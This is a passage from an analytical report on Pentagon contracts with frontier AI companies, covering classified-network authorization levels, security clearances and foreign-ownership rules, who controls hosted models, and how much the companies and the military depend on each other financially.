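The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. The government changed its account more than once. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but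 gave no definite date. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Jacob Bliss, a Defense Department spokesperson, later said that the phrase doesn't appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

Some of this is common ground. Evans himself attributes the wording to the department, so nobody seriously disputes that the buyer asked for a model that would refuse less. The two denials differ in scope, though. OpenAI says it never agreed to such language, while Bliss spoke only of active contracts, and his statement would be true even if an earlier, superseded version had contained the phrase. The signed P00003 would probably settle the matter. The February 27 amendment won't, because it has a section with the same heading and the government blacked out the text beneath it. (The Intercept has a separate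 lawsuit against OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses in both articles.)

If OpenAI's account is right, the company turned down a term about how its model behaves and still signed a larger deal within weeks, which is evidence against the idea that the department can dictate terms to its suppliers. If the first answer from the government's lawyer was right, the department got a say in how a supplier trains a special version of its model, though the term would not have applied to the ChatGPT that everyone else uses.

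### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The German broadcaster DW counted seven, leaving out Oracle. The department excluded Anthropic because of their dispute over limits on military use.

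The announcement calls all eight companies "frontier" AI companies, which stretches the term. SpaceX (through xAI), OpenAI and Google build leading models, but Nvidia is best known for the chips that others use to train models, and Reflection is a startup that develops open-source models. The other three, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, are with Google the only holders of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. The department can now deal with the companies that make models and those that host them as one group of suppliers for classified AI.

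The eight companies will provide resources to deploy their products at impact level 6, the secret level, and at the higher level 7. The stated purpose is "lawful operational use". That wording doesn't mention the companies' own usage policies, although OpenAI had tied its pilot to its policies a year earlier. The department didn't publish prices, durations or contract types, and its payments to the eight may range from almost nothing to a great deal.

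Most defense staff use these models at a lower classification level, through the GenAI.mil portal. According to the May announcement, 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and setting up hundreds of thousands of AI agents.

These totals amount to light use per person. Tens of millions of prompts from 1.3 million people over five months average at least 8 and fewer than 80 each, or at most about 15 a month. Presumably many people tried the portal a few times and left, while a smaller number used it every day. The figures also predate August 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal, so they don't show how staff choose among rival models.

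Now that three companies share the portal, an officer who dislikes Gemini's summary of a maintenance report can try ChatGPT's without a new contract. The department says it wants to prevent "AI vendor lock", and easy switching is one way to do so. It also means the companies have to compete for users as they would in an ordinary market, and the department could get more out of that competition by telling them which tasks its staff find their models bad at.

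### Adapted products or directed development?

Most of what the companies agreed to in 2025 and 2026 looks like adapting existing models for one customer, which doesn't count as directed development. Officials asked for prototypes, training, advice and versions suited to classified work.

The visible spending supports the same conclusion. A commitment of $2 million gives the department little influence over how a company spends its research budget. The hope of receiving the other $198 million, or larger contracts later, might give it more. But a company seeking revenue should develop whatever sells, and the military is only one of its markets.

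All four contracts contain language about "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In this process, officials repeatedly try a model on their own problems, tell the company where it fails, and get back a better version. The released language is compatible with two ways of making those repairs. The company could make them in a separate military model, leaving the public product unchanged. It could also make them in the main model because keeping two versions in step costs too much, in which case military feedback would shape the product everyone uses.

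Any large customer's complaints can have this effect. If a bank keeps finding arithmetic errors, the company will probably improve the model's arithmetic for other users too. The Defense Department would differ from other customers if it could compel the company to act, for example through a contract that makes the company change its public model, lets officials approve or delay a release, or keeps certain researchers on military projects. The Intercept's two articles report no such clause. They report that the department asked for fewer refusals in a special version, and that OpenAI says it turned the request down.

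However, such a clause would most likely be in the missing passages. Later versions of the 2025 agreements added new deliverables, and the government removed their descriptions, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality. As a result, readers can see that a company will hold seminars and attend exercises, but often not what it must build.

| Agreement | What is public | What is still hidden |
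|---|---|---|
| Later versions of the 2025 agreements | The companies took on additional deliverables | What those deliverables are |
| OpenAI's P00003, February 2026 | A version asking for "minimal refusal rates" | The version that OpenAI and the department call final |
| OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 | OpenAI engineers can work inside military commands | The sections on system oversight and on "Mission Models" |
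| Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks | Both companies reached one | The contract documents |
| May 2026 agreements with Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection | The companies' names, the networks and the general purpose | Prices, durations and conditions |

The Intercept's lawsuit may fill some of these gaps, since the site is still waiting for the classified-network contracts of OpenAI's competitors. The contracts it describes are with the four 2025 suppliers, so they don't cover the five companies in the table's last row.

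Spending records are getting harder to use as a substitute. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Researchers used to find many military AI contracts in another federal database, but the Trump administration has begun to phase out anonymous access to it.

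Even a complete set of contracts would not show all of the government's influence on the companies. An official can mention informally that the department would like a model that runs on a ship with a poor connection, and a company that wants the next order may start building one. To detect that kind of direction, outsiders would need to compare what the companies build after such conversations with what they had planned to build before, and only the companies have those plans.

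## What does approval for classified work require, and whom does it tie together?

A signed agreement doesn't by itself put an AI model on a classified network. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported on the day of the May 2026 announcement that some of the eight companies were still finalizing the details, and that the Defense Department had not said when their models would be available. Before staff can use a model on secret data, officials have to accept the security risk of the cloud it runs in and the particular system that uses it. They also have to clear the company that handles the data and some of its managers and staff. Different offices grant these approvals, so a company can get one and still wait a long time for the next.

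### From civilian clouds to secret ones

A cloud company usually starts with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which runs a common security check for cloud services across the federal government. An independent firm tests a service once, and hundreds of agencies can reuse the results, but each agency still has to decide whether to accept the risk for its own data. FedRAMP now calls its approval a certification. According to its *What's Changing in 2026*, many people inside and outside government mistook the earlier "FedRAMP authorization" for permission to operate anywhere.

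Under the older version of this process, a company needs an agency willing to sponsor it. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recounts that agencies told the Government Accountability Office they wanted new cloud services but balked at the cost of sponsoring them, which could include hiring staff. FedRAMP has been loosening the requirement. A proposal described in Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* would give companies partway through the process a limited period to finish without a sponsor. In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* announced a temporary route for companies that had lost their sponsor. It also opened FedRAMP 20x, a newer process that relies on measurable, reusable evidence of security, to all cloud companies. FedRAMP will stop accepting applications under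 the older process on June 11, 2027.

These reforms help less with military work. FedRAMP has replaced its low, moderate and high grades with classes A to D. As of June 2026, it had dates for opening 20x to classes A to C, but only a planned pilot for class D. The Defense Department also has its own requirements, and requires a sponsor from the department, for anything more sensitive than impact level 2.

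DISA defines the levels of that scale in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Four remain, because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them.

| Level | Data | Who may share the cloud | Which of the provider's staff may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Any customer, including the public | No restriction by nationality |
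| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy says agencies must protect | Mainly American governments and the contractors that support them | U.S. citizens, nationals and certain residents |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them | U.S. citizens, nationals and certain residents |
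| 6 | Information classified up to secret | Federal agencies on secret networks and contractors doing secret work for the department | U.S. citizens only |

The line between levels 4 and 5 is less clear than the table suggests. It depends largely on whether a system counts as a "national security system". Carroll notes that some guidance lets commanders decide this, and commanders tend to think their own systems are critical. A supplier may therefore face more expensive requirements because its customer considers its own mission critical.

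For level 2, a moderate or high approval under FedRAMP's old grades is normally enough. From level 4 up, a cloud service needs a provisional authorization from DISA. A part of the department must first sponsor the service. An accredited outside firm then tests it against FedRAMP's requirements and DISA's additions, DISA's assessors check the firm's report, and a DISA official decides whether to authorize it. A service authorized at one level is automatically authorized at the lower ones. Each authorization covers only one service, so a company that launches another must apply again.

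Level 6 also requires the provider to run the service on physically separate infrastructure that none of its ordinary customers use, with private connections to the department's secret network. DISA expects this infrastructure to closely copy the provider's commercial cloud. Only a company with a federal contract may offer the service. A newcomer would have to pay for an isolated data center full of AI chips to serve a single government, and it couldn't sell the spare capacity to anyone else, so renting space from a company that has already built one is much easier.

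### The using agency's own decision

A provisional authorization only makes a service eligible for use. Before the Army logistics command can run a language model on its secret maintenance records, its own authorizing official must formally accept the risk of that use by signing an authorization to operate. Only a government official can accept the risk, although a contractor can carry out the tests.

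The decision covers the users and their procedures as well as the software. Carroll explains that if a medical command wants to use the same model to search patient records, it normally needs a separate authorization. An authorization signed by an official of a single military service or agency is valid only within that organization, although the department can issue an enterprise-wide one for software services it wants everyone to use. The process is shorter if the host already has a provisional authorization. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises that military customers can reuse its provisional authorization as evidence and so need less time, but it doesn't say how much less.

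Finding the right official can be the hardest part of getting approval. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, for areas such as aircraft, finance and space operations, and companies have no access to a directory of them. The officials use different forms and select different requirements from a federal catalog of more than 1,000. Some keep their forms on internal websites that outside companies can't open. So suppliers go "authorizing official shopping", looking for anyone who has the right authority, some free time and perhaps a reputation for asking for less paperwork.

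Carroll searched public and internal government records for how long all this takes on average and found no figure, either for the whole process or for its stages. She reports one cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which authorizations took up to 36 months, three times the one year that a department purchasing program allows for delivering new software. Waits for passwords or website access delayed more than half of the projects. At least one program found officials with backlogs of more than a year. These examples come from people with reason to complain, and an easy approval on a well-known cloud may go much faster.

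Costs are just as poorly documented, though DISA's guide specifies who pays in one case. When no other federal assessment of a service exists, the military organization that wants it must provide the resources for a full one, so it may well choose something already approved.

The department is trying to speed up authorizations. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes a new process that relies on automation and constant monitoring and is meant to replace the current one. Officials announced it in September 2025, but in August 2026 Carroll still described slow authorizations as a major obstacle.

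### What "Impact Level 7" means

The May 2026 announcement also mentioned a level 7, although DISA's scale stops at 6. The War Department didn't define level 7, and journalists described it differently. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* said it supports "highly restricted data". Breaking Defense called it a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", and BeInCrypto's *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies* took it to mean top secret.

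All of these are probably close to the truth. DISA's guide for cloud providers and its companion for military users, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), both exclude missions above secret. The companies also describe their approvals in terms of classification. Leigh Palmer, a vice president at Google's public-sector business, announced a level 6 authorization for the company's isolated cloud and listed its "Top Secret" accreditation separately, without calling it level 7 (Palmer, 2025). Microsoft likewise offers its defense and intelligence products "from unclassified to Secret and Top Secret". "Level 7" is best read as shorthand for networks above secret, mainly top-secret ones, rather than as a further grade in DISA's published scale with its own requirements.

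This makes the announcement harder to interpret, because different officials have authority over networks classified above secret. The Defense Department's chief information officer delegates authority over military systems to the services and commands. A system that handles sensitive compartmented information also needs an authorization from the intelligence agencies, whose authority to grant it comes from the chief information officer of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. This category usually covers raw intelligence, which could reveal a source or a method.

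Only a few military officials can grant approval for both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so a targeting system that combines a unit's own drone video with raw intercepts may need two approvals, under two sets of guidance. The intelligence approval is especially hard for outsiders because the agencies keep their lists of authorizing officials on networks that an uncleared company can't reach. Carroll expects double approvals to become a more common bottleneck as military systems take in more raw intelligence. The need for two approvals also means that neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies alone can approve a model for use everywhere.

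### Clearing the company

Classified work requires approval of the company as well as its product. The main company approval is a facility clearance, which despite its name covers the company as a legal entity. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, grants it. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company and show that it needs access to classified information for a particular piece of work. For example, a larger contractor might sponsor a small AI developer whose model it wants to use.

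The agency then looks at who runs the company. Some senior managers, including the person in overall charge and the one responsible for security, need personal clearances. DISA's rules for level 6 extend to "top-level corporate management", but not every executive needs a clearance. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) explains that who is covered depends on the company's structure, and that a company can use exclusion arrangements to keep certain people or a parent company away from classified information. InfusionPoints sells help with these approvals, so it has an interest in making them sound demanding.

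The June 30, 2026 version of DISA's guide tightened the rules for ordinary staff, according to the consultancy's account. Anyone with access to a system at level 4, 5 or 6 now counts as an administrator and needs a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind the government uses for secret clearances. In January 2025 the minimum at level 4 was the less thorough Tier 2. The wider definition of administrator could include an engineer who is on call twice a year, or an outside vendor's support staff. At level 6, staff must also be citizens, be eligible for classified access and need it for their work. The January 2025 guide required at least five people with the more thorough Tier 5 investigation for higher-level meetings with the government.

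The buildings need approval too. At level 6, the department's own data centers must keep servers in a secure room that meets the standard for open storage of secret information, which allows drives to stay in racks instead of safes. Sensitive compartmented information requires a more heavily protected room. Cleaners without the required background investigation can enter server rooms with an escort, but an escort isn't enough to permit remote logins.

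The last part of the review concerns foreign ownership, control or influence. Even a purely financial investor can set it off. The government asks what the investor owns, whether it can appoint directors, and whether the company depends on foreign loans or sales. If it finds a risk, federal rules provide a series of remedies that grow stricter as the investor's power increases:

- A foreign shareholder without enough votes for a board seat can usually be handled with a board resolution, in which the company formally shuts the shareholder out of classified matters.
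- A shareholder who is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company calls for a security control agreement. The company adds cleared American directors from outside, whom the government must approve, and forms a board committee to oversee security.
- A foreign owner who does control the company needs a special security agreement, which has similar outside directors and tighter limits. The company may need further approval for the most sensitive information.
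- Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner hands its votes to cleared American citizens whom the government has approved. They run the company, and the owner keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling it.

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund owns 8 percent of an AI developer and has no right to choose a director. A board resolution would probably be enough to address the foreign ownership. If the fund bought 60 percent, the government could require it to give up day-to-day control of the part of the business that does classified work. Few government purchasing conditions interfere this much in how a company is run, and the company can avoid these by giving up classified work or turning down the investor.

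### A model's route through a host

A frontier developer can avoid building an isolated data center by going through a company that already has one. Anthropic did this through Palantir and Amazon. In November 2024 the three companies announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's level 6 environment, on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's servers and Palantir's software were already approved, so officials didn't have to examine the whole arrangement from scratch. Breaking Defense noted that Claude later became part of Palantir's Maven toolkit.

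Carroll estimates that an application designed to run inside an approved platform can inherit more than 80 percent of the required security measures, such as firewalls and access controls, leaving the developer and its customer to handle the rest. She lists Palantir's Foundry among the commercial platforms that offer this. An online service that runs on someone else's approved cloud still needs its own provisional authorization, and the main contractor is responsible for everything the service runs on.

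OpenAI's models had a shorter route to approval because Microsoft both ran the cloud and sold the models as a service on it. In May 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 on an intelligence-agency cloud with no internet connection. A host that sells the model as its own product deals with the security officials itself, so the developer can be less involved.

Who controls the model after installation is harder to trace. DISA's guides cover cloud services in general, but the way they divide the work shows roughly who can do what with a model that a host runs on an isolated network.

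| Action | Model developer | Host or integrator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Supplies a new version but can't install it over the internet | Brings the files in and installs them | Reviews significant changes and can reject the risk |
| Monitor | Sees what the host or customer chooses to pass on | Watches the service for faults and attacks | Watches the network and can keep records of use |
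| Switch off | Can end its license or stop supplying new versions | Can shut the service down, probably in breach of contract | Can disconnect the system or withdraw its approval |

The developer's position is weak mainly because the secret network is isolated. On a commercial service, the developer can replace a model overnight, read the logs its contract allows it to see, and block a customer who breaks its rules. On a secret network, it would need cleared staff on site or the host's cooperation to do any of this. That would help explain why Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in a particular airstrike. OpenAI's arrangement may differ because its engineers work inside the military, but the government has blacked out the oversight section of its contract.

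The host has more physical control but also works under limits. DISA tells military users to encrypt stored data with keys that only they control, so that the provider's staff can't read the files. But a model has to work on readable text, so this encryption doesn't protect a prompt while the model is processing it. Protection then depends on how the host has set up its servers and on its cleared staff. When a unit rents bare servers and installs an openly available model, the host maintains the machines, the unit manages everything on them, and the developer has no practical role.

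Government officials have the most ways to turn a model off. A user's authorizing official can stop accepting the risk of using it. DISA can revoke a provisional authorization, though in its guide it calls this "an extreme measure" and promises to work with the provider first. In an emergency, a watch officer at the organization that defends a system against cyberattacks can decide to disconnect it, according to DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*. Agencies can disconnect a model much faster than they can learn to work without it. When the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, it allowed them six months, and military users were slow to give the products up.

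### Four possible ties

A company that needs a sponsor has a reason to keep that sponsor happy, which could make it reluctant to refuse awkward requests. The existence of a "Lost Sponsor" route shows that companies do lose their sponsors. But the sponsors are scattered, and if one command loses interest, another can take over. There are also many authorizing officials, which frustrates suppliers but would make it hard to steer the industry through them. The department deliberately separates its security officials from its buyers, so the person who accepts a model's security risk normally isn't the one negotiating how the military may use it. Agencies don't always act together. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. Provisional authorizations do go through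 a single official at DISA, but the published grounds for refusing or revoking one concern security and compliance with contracts.

Dependence on the few hosts with isolated clouds is a firmer tie. It connects a model developer first to a hyperscaler, and only through it to the government. DISA warns that if a host's authorization fails, a service that relies on it may lose its own. One decision about Amazon's cloud could therefore affect several rival models at once, as well as the integrators that sell them. There is a good reason for the isolation, since secret data shouldn't share servers with public websites, and any qualified company may bid to provide it. A developer can also install its model with two hosts to avoid depending on either one, but this adds cost and still leaves it dealing with companies that the state has approved.

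The state can put government-approved directors on a company's board, but their job is only to keep a foreign owner away from secrets and from decisions about classified work. They have no duty to make the company build what the military wants, and an American-controlled company with small foreign investors is unlikely to need them. A cloud provider must also give six months' notice of a possible change of ownership, so that DISA can review its authorization and customers can move their data. A buyer in a hurry might dislike the delay, and an AI company that expects to sell itself or raise foreign money might consult Washington before it signs anything. The same rules apply to shipyards and radio makers without making them part of the state.

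Large companies can usually keep much of this inside a subsidiary. The subsidiary holds the clearance and employs the cleared staff, while the parent formally excludes itself from classified information. Google, for example, does its government business through Google Public Sector. This works well for a conglomerate whose military and consumer products are unrelated, but less well for frontier AI, because the subsidiary sells a version of a model that the parent trains. To learn how its model performs in classified work, the parent may have to depend on a few employees who can give it only a general answer.

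Secrecy is the fourth possible tie. Cleared staff can't tell their colleagues what they have seen, even if a colleague is responsible for the company's policy on military use. An engineer who learns that a model misidentified a hospital could report it to the customer and to cleared managers, but not to the safety team that might know how to fix it. Cleared staff may come to have more in common with the officials they work with than with the rest of their company, and their jobs depend on a clearance that the government can take away. But banks and aircraft makers face similar restrictions when they do secret work, and the number of people involved may be small. Secrecy also makes it harder for the state to direct development. If military feedback is classified, the company can't freely use it to train the model it sells to the public, and the employees who know what the military wants can't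 explain to most of the researchers why they should build it.

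## How much do the companies and the defense buyer depend on each other?

An AI developer can escape the demands of secret work by giving up that work. Whether it can do so without serious harm depends mostly on how much of its income comes from the military and what else the government could do to it. The Defense Department depends on developers too, because a command that has built its planning around one company's model can't drop it overnight, even if the secretary of defense orders it to.

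### What a dominant buyer can do

The economist Joan Robinson brought the word monopsony, meaning a market with only one buyer, into use in 1933, and textbooks still derive the buyer's price much as she did. Suppose the Defense Department were the only customer for a certain kind of computing, sold by the hour. To get more hours, it would have to offer a higher price and pay that price for every hour it bought, including hours that companies would have sold for less. One more hour would therefore add more to the department's total bill than the price of that hour. The department would do best to keep the price down by buying somewhat less than it would in a competitive market.

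Call the price p, and call the value to the department of the last hour it buys v. The remaining quantity, e, measures how readily supply responds to price: it is the percentage by which companies increase what they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. An extra hour costs the department p, plus another p/e because the price of all the other hours has gone up. The department stops buying when that total equals v, so:

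p = v / (1 + 1/e)

If e is 1, a price cut of 1 percent makes companies withdraw 1 percent of their supply, and the department pays half of what the last hour is worth to it. An hour worth $10 sells for $5. If e is 20, the same cut makes companies withdraw 20 percent of their supply, so the department divides the hour's value by 1.05 and pays $9.52.

Companies with large commercial markets resemble the second case. A data center that serves the Army one month can serve banks and software firms the next, so the department can't push the price far below what those customers would pay.

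The isolated data centers for secret work are an exception. A hyperscaler can refuse a low offer before it builds one, but afterwards it can't sell the spare capacity to anyone else. It would then supply almost as much at a low price as at a high one, so the department could in principle force the price down. A sensible company would anticipate this and ask for a guaranteed minimum, or build only what it expects to fill. AI developers that rent space from a host have much less money at stake.

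The formula also assumes many small sellers and one price for all of them, but the department bargains with a handful of very large companies. A low price can have causes other than a buyer's monopsony power. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 for a year, presumably to win users rather than because they couldn't do without the government's business.

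Leverage over a company's conduct depends on what each side would do without a deal. Suppose a developer would make a $30 million profit on a defense contract and could make $25 million by selling the same computing to banks. Refusing the contract would cost it $5 million, so it will turn down any condition that would cost it more than that, for example by making researchers resign or customers leave. But even a small customer can have great leverage if it can damage the rest of a supplier's business. If the government can also frighten away commercial customers who bring in $500 million of profit, the developer might accept a condition that costs it up to $505 million, although the government hasn't offered it any more money.

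### Contractors as an arm of government

In a 1968 article in the *American Economic Review*, "Arms and the American Economy", the economist Murray Weidenbaum argued that heavy reliance on military sales was making the Defense Department's main suppliers and the department itself more alike. Weidenbaum had worked at Boeing and later became President Ronald Reagan's first chief economic adviser. He argued that the department made decisions that a company's managers normally make. It chose the products, supplied much of the capital through government-owned plants and payments before delivery, and regulated how companies ran their operations. The companies took fewer risks of their own and came to resemble government arsenals.

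John Kenneth Galbraith reached a similar conclusion from the political left. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that the specialists who run large corporations and the officials who buy from them come to share the same goals, until the distinction between the two organizations hardly matters. He thought that each side influenced the other and that the company often shaped what the government wanted. Two years later, in the *New York Times Magazine*, he concluded that the big specialized weapons firms were already effectively public and that the government should nationalize them.

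Their argument depends on firms being specialized. Weidenbaum was describing firms that sold mainly to the military and had little success selling anything else. Boeing itself sold airliners around the world, and its military customers had no say over those. Applying the argument to AI companies requires knowing what share of their sales goes to the military.

### The share of revenue

If the department spent the full $200 million allowed under OpenAI's two-year 2025 agreement, OpenAI would receive an average of $100 million a year. That assumption is generous, since the recorded commitment is about $2 million.

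AI companies usually describe their size with a run rate, which projects sales from a recent short period over a full year. No auditor has checked the figures here. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Axios had reported in late September that it was nearing $70 billion. The lower figure looks safer because PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* also put the rate near $50 billion, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* gives sales for July to September equivalent to $40 billion a year.

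Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its revenue run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026; Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). False statements in a filing carry legal penalties, so the number is more reliable than an anonymous leak, but it is still a projection. The two developers have also counted revenue differently in the past, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

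Perez reported $3.9 billion in orders under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Split evenly among the four cloud companies that hold the contract, that comes to $975 million each, or roughly $350 million a year since the contract began. The even split is only a rough assumption, and it probably understates Amazon's share. The figures for Amazon's cloud business, Palantir and Lockheed Martin come from their annual reports for 2024.

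| Company | Yearly revenue | Defense or government sales | Share | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion, run rate | $100 million, if the department spends the full ceiling | 0.2 percent | Unaudited, from press reports |
| Anthropic | About $81 billion, run rate | $100 million, on the same assumption and ignoring its exclusion | 0.1 percent | Unaudited, from the company |
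| Amazon's cloud business | $108 billion | $350 million, on an even split | 0.3 percent | Audited revenue, assumed split |
| Palantir | $2.9 billion | $1.2 billion from all U.S. government agencies | 42 percent | Audited |
| Lockheed Martin | $71 billion | About $46 billion from the Defense Department | 65 percent | Audited |

At these rates OpenAI takes in $100 million in less than a day. It takes in $2 million, the amount the department had committed by March 2026, in about 20 minutes. The share would be small even if the run rates were somewhat wrong. It would fall to 0.14 percent if the $70 billion figure for OpenAI were right, and rise to 0.4 percent if the company's true revenue were half of what the press reports.

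Anthropic's own disclosure fits these estimates. All its government contracts together bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to its IPO prospectus, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* describes from a Reuters report. The company has also grown very quickly since its dispute with the department began. Poulson cites a *Financial Times* report that its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026, and it has more than quadrupled since. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but it plainly didn't need the military's money.

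xAI is harder to place because SpaceX owns it. SpaceX launches military satellites, and its own prospectus calls good relations with government agencies critical to its business. Grok's military sales may be tiny and its parent company may still have strong reasons not to offend the Pentagon. Google and Microsoft also do plenty of other government work, but against the size of their advertising and software businesses it matters far less.

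Lockheed Martin and, to a lesser extent, Palantir come much closer to what Weidenbaum described. Lockheed made only about 1 percent of its 2024 sales to American commercial customers, and most of its other non-Pentagon sales were to foreign governments, which usually need Washington's permission to buy. If it lost the Defense Department's business, it couldn't sell F-35 fighters to commercial customers instead. Palantir earned 55 percent of its 2024 revenue from governments at home and abroad, but the other 45 percent came from businesses, which gave it an alternative to government sales.

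Weidenbaum's other signs support the same conclusion. The military doesn't finance the frontier AI companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from investors in its November 2026 listing. Defense revenue of $100 million a year would take more than 800 years to reach that total. The department had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk eight months before the listing. Government security rules affect how the companies run their classified work, but that work is a small part of what they do.

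### From 51 prime contractors to 5

Arms makers show how much a buyer can change an industry when the suppliers have no other customers. In 1993, with the Cold War over, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives at a dinner, later known among them as the "Last Supper", that the Defense Department's shrinking budget could no longer support all of their companies. The department also agreed to reimburse some of the costs of merging, and a wave of mergers followed. The department's report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) counts 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors (companies that sign the main contract and hire subcontractors) in the 1990s and 5 by 2022.

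Perry used purchasing to reorganize an industry without nationalizing any company or issuing an order. He only had to forecast lower spending and provide some help with the bills. A frontier AI company wouldn't respond the same way. If the Pentagon announced that it would buy no more language models, OpenAI would lose a few hours' revenue.

The mergers also weakened the department's bargaining position. It still had the only large budget, but it now had few sellers to choose from. According to the 2022 report, the number of companies making fixed-wing military aircraft had fallen from eight to three, and three companies supplied 90 percent of the department's missiles. In 1998 the government sued to block another merger, Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman. Economists call a market with a lone buyer and one or two sellers a bilateral monopoly. Neither side can easily leave, and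 the price depends on who bargains better. The government's dependence on its suppliers was already clear in 1971, when Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to keep Lockheed in business. Heavy dependence on the state made these firms part of the military establishment, as Weidenbaum predicted, but it didn't make them do what the government wanted or keep their prices low.

With AI, the department has done the opposite, going from one model on its classified networks to eight suppliers. Adding suppliers is easier when commercial customers keep them in business.

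### How large an AI budget would have to be

American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, so 10 percent is a reasonable threshold for serious dependence. At their latest revenue run rates, OpenAI would need about $5 billion a year from the Defense Department to reach that threshold, and Anthropic about $8 billion. The combined $13 billion is almost exactly what the department requested for autonomy in its fiscal year 2026 budget.

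That request was for $13.4 billion, very little of it for language models. About $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, and much of the rest was for boats, submarines and ground vehicles. A drone maker might come to depend on such a budget. A frontier AI company could do so only if the department shifted money to it from these machines, or increased the budget and spent the increase on models and computing. The successor to the military's main cloud contract won't create that dependence by itself. If four companies split its entire $21.6 billion ceiling evenly over ten years, each would receive $540 million a year.

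But the department could afford to become a dominant customer, since $13 billion is a little over 1 percent of its budget of about $1 trillion. Giving every soldier an AI agent that runs all day, or building large data centers for secret training, could cost that much within a few years. The low share in 2026 reflects what the military has chosen to buy so far, and it could rise quickly if the military bought more while OpenAI's growth stalled. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's quarterly results were running nearly 20 percent below its internal projections. A company that has disappointed its investors may value a large, reliable customer more than one would expect from the amount that customer now spends.

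The developers also have large bills to pay. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and the company expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030. The total is 11 times its annualized sales. Anthropic can do without the Pentagon's $100 million, but it needs the business subscriptions that pay for its data centers. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which also draws on the prospectus, reports the company's warning to investors that the government's attitude could affect those customers. The government's leverage over Anthropic therefore comes mainly from its ability to hurt the company's other sales.

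SpaceX, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, is also a defense contractor. Anthropic's agreements to rent computing from SpaceX's AI unit cover up to $120.5 billion of spending through 2029. Anthropic expected the payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month. At that rate, it would pay SpaceX roughly as much in a day as the Pentagon might have paid Anthropic in a year. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that either side can end the deals with three to six months' notice, and that he would end them if Anthropic were doing something "really terrible for the world". A government that wanted to hurt Anthropic could pressure SpaceX to end the deals, because SpaceX values its own military contracts. Nothing suggests that anyone has tried this, and SpaceX would lose a very good customer if it agreed.

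### How far the military relied on Claude

When the dispute with Anthropic began, the military's most important use of Claude was inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. TechSpot reports that Claude had also been used in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early 2026.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department on February 27 to phase out Anthropic within six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from March that U.S. Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the bombing campaign despite the ban, including for "target identification". This didn't strictly break the order, which allowed time for a handover. But the department probably would not have gone to war using software from a company it was calling a danger to national security if it could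 have switched easily.

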